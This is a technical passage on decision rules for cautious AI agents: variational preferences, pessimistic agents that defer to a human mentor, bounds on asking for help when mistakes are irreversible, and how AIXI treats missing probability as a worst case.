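The more concave φ is, the more weight the agent gives to low expected values. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a sure 0.35 and a bet A, worth 0.3 or 0.7 depending on which of two probabilities an event has. Suppose it considers both probabilities equally likely and uses φ(x) = −e^(−θx). With θ = 10, it values A the same as a sure 0.37 and takes the bet. With θ = 20, it values A the same as only 0.33 and takes the sure payoff. As θ grows, the agent's choices approach those of maxmin.

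This rule takes every distribution in the set into account, but it requires a precise prior over them. Such a prior is reasonable for an urn, whereas a household robot would need one over all the ways people might react to its past behaviour. Robust hypotheses exist because no tractable prior of that kind is likely to contain the truth.

*Variational preferences*, due to Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini in 2006, keep the minimum but attach a penalty c(p) ≥ 0 to each distribution:

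$$V(f) = \min_p \big( \mathbb{E}_p[f] + c(p) \big).$$

Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. A common alternative sets the penalty to κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀, so distributions far from p₀ count for less. V(f) then equals −κ ln 𝔼[e^(−f/κ)], with the expectation taken under p₀.

In this version the penalty is infinite for any distribution that allows something p₀ rules out, so the agent considers the disaster only if p₀ gives it some probability. If that probability is one in a million and κ = 200, the agent values the action at 0.97 and accepts it. If all payoffs double, to 2 and −2,000, the value falls to −2.4 and the agent refuses. Variational preferences therefore violate positive homogeneity, one of the three axioms for a coherent lower prevision. A designer who switches from measuring rewards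 in dollars to cents has to rescale κ to keep the agent's preferences the same.

In return, the guarantee weakens gradually as the penalty c(p) grows. If p is the true distribution, the expected value of f is at least V(f) − c(p) by the definition of V, whereas maxmin gives no guarantee once p lies outside the set. This may be the most useful property of any rule in this group for an agent whose models are all slightly wrong. Infradistributions can already represent the penalty with the offset b in an a-measure.

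### A pessimist with a mentor

All of these rules change how cautious an agent is, but none gives it information about what an untested action would do. Cohen and Hutter instead keep the agent pessimistic and give it someone to ask. Their agent maintains a Bayesian posterior over a countable class of world-models, each of which gives a single probability distribution over observations and rewards for every history and action. At each step, it ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected return over those models is highest. A policy's expected return under a mixture of models is never below its lowest expected return under the individual models, so this amounts to maxmin over a credal set that the agent rebuilds at each step. With β = 0.95, the models it ignores have a combined weight of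 less than 5%.

An agent that plans for the worst case would seldom explore, so it may defer to a mentor, such as a human, who chooses an action on its behalf. To decide when to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and computes how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero.

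Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The number c_E compares this with the weight of a second model, which agrees with μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after.

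Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the second model. Any action that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. The only risk is that the weight of the true model falls too far, and the chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k.

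The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, but they do have to make β very high. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, limiting the failure probability to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w(μ) by letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's models, an assumption that robust hypotheses are meant to relax. Cohen and Hutter can make the class of models extremely large, but they then have no tractable algorithm. They also assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so that the agent runs out of acceptable actions only finitely often. They give no finite-time bounds on performance.

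The agent can also be too cautious. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor takes the decisive step. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, as long as a program can recognise such actions quickly enough. The agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent ends up choosing the first more than half the time.

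### Becoming independent of help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later studied how much help an agent needs from a mentor when some mistakes are irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they proved that in general any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

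Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this positive result to reward. They object that guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state. An agent already in hell passes this test, because nothing either of them could do there matters. Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent in the same state and let each act separately, so a fatal first move leaves the agent almost T behind the mentor in total reward over T steps.

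Their agent uses no credal set. It describes each situation as a point in n-dimensional space and assumes *local generalisation*: if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, taking it in another adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Before taking an action, the agent measures the distance to the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that action when asked. If the distance exceeds T^(−1/(n+1)), it asks for help. Otherwise it acts on what it has learned, and occasionally asks questions to improve its predictions of the mentor.

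A catastrophe can cost all later reward, so the agent's total excess risk has to shrink to zero as T grows, and not merely its average risk per step. Plaut and colleagues prove that it does. Multiplying that risk by the roughly T steps of reward at stake gives a regret of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and other factors, and the number of questions grows at the same rate. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps asks for help on about 10% of them when n is 2, but on 53% when n is 10. With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² steps to bring the share down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than linear for large n, and that measuring similarity perfectly amounts to an unsolved problem in machine learning. They suggest that data collected in advance could reduce the number of questions.

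Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier method, published by Kosoy in 2019, in which the agent approaches the optimal reward as long as the mentor avoids unsafe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires finitely many states and hypotheses. In all of this work, the mentor supplies information about irreversible harm that no decision rule could extract from the agent's own experience.

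### Worst cases in a universal agent

A theory can also make an agent pessimistic without anyone intending it. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, maximises expected reward under a mixture of all hypotheses that a program can approximate from below. Some of these programs stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The mixture's probabilities for the next observation may therefore add up to less than one. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more reward.

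Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent's belief is then a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter calculate values with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected value over the set. They prove that if rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives exactly AIXI's standard value, because the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. AIXI is therefore already a maxmin agent in how it treats the missing probability.

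With other rewards, the two interpretations give different values, and the worst case is not always the more cautious one. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the hypothesis stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because 1 is the smallest possible reward. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the maxmin agent chooses it, while an agent that interprets stopping as death chooses action 1. If all rewards are negative, the maxmin agent is the more cautious one, because death would end the losses, while an ignorant agent expects the largest possible losses to continue.

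A technical advantage of interpreting missing probability as ignorance is that, under suitable conditions on the utility function, a program can approximate the agent's value ever more closely from below. This is not true in general when stopping means death and rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter do not treat this advantage as an argument for caution. They say that the ignorance interpretation does not by itself justify pessimism, and that one might instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.
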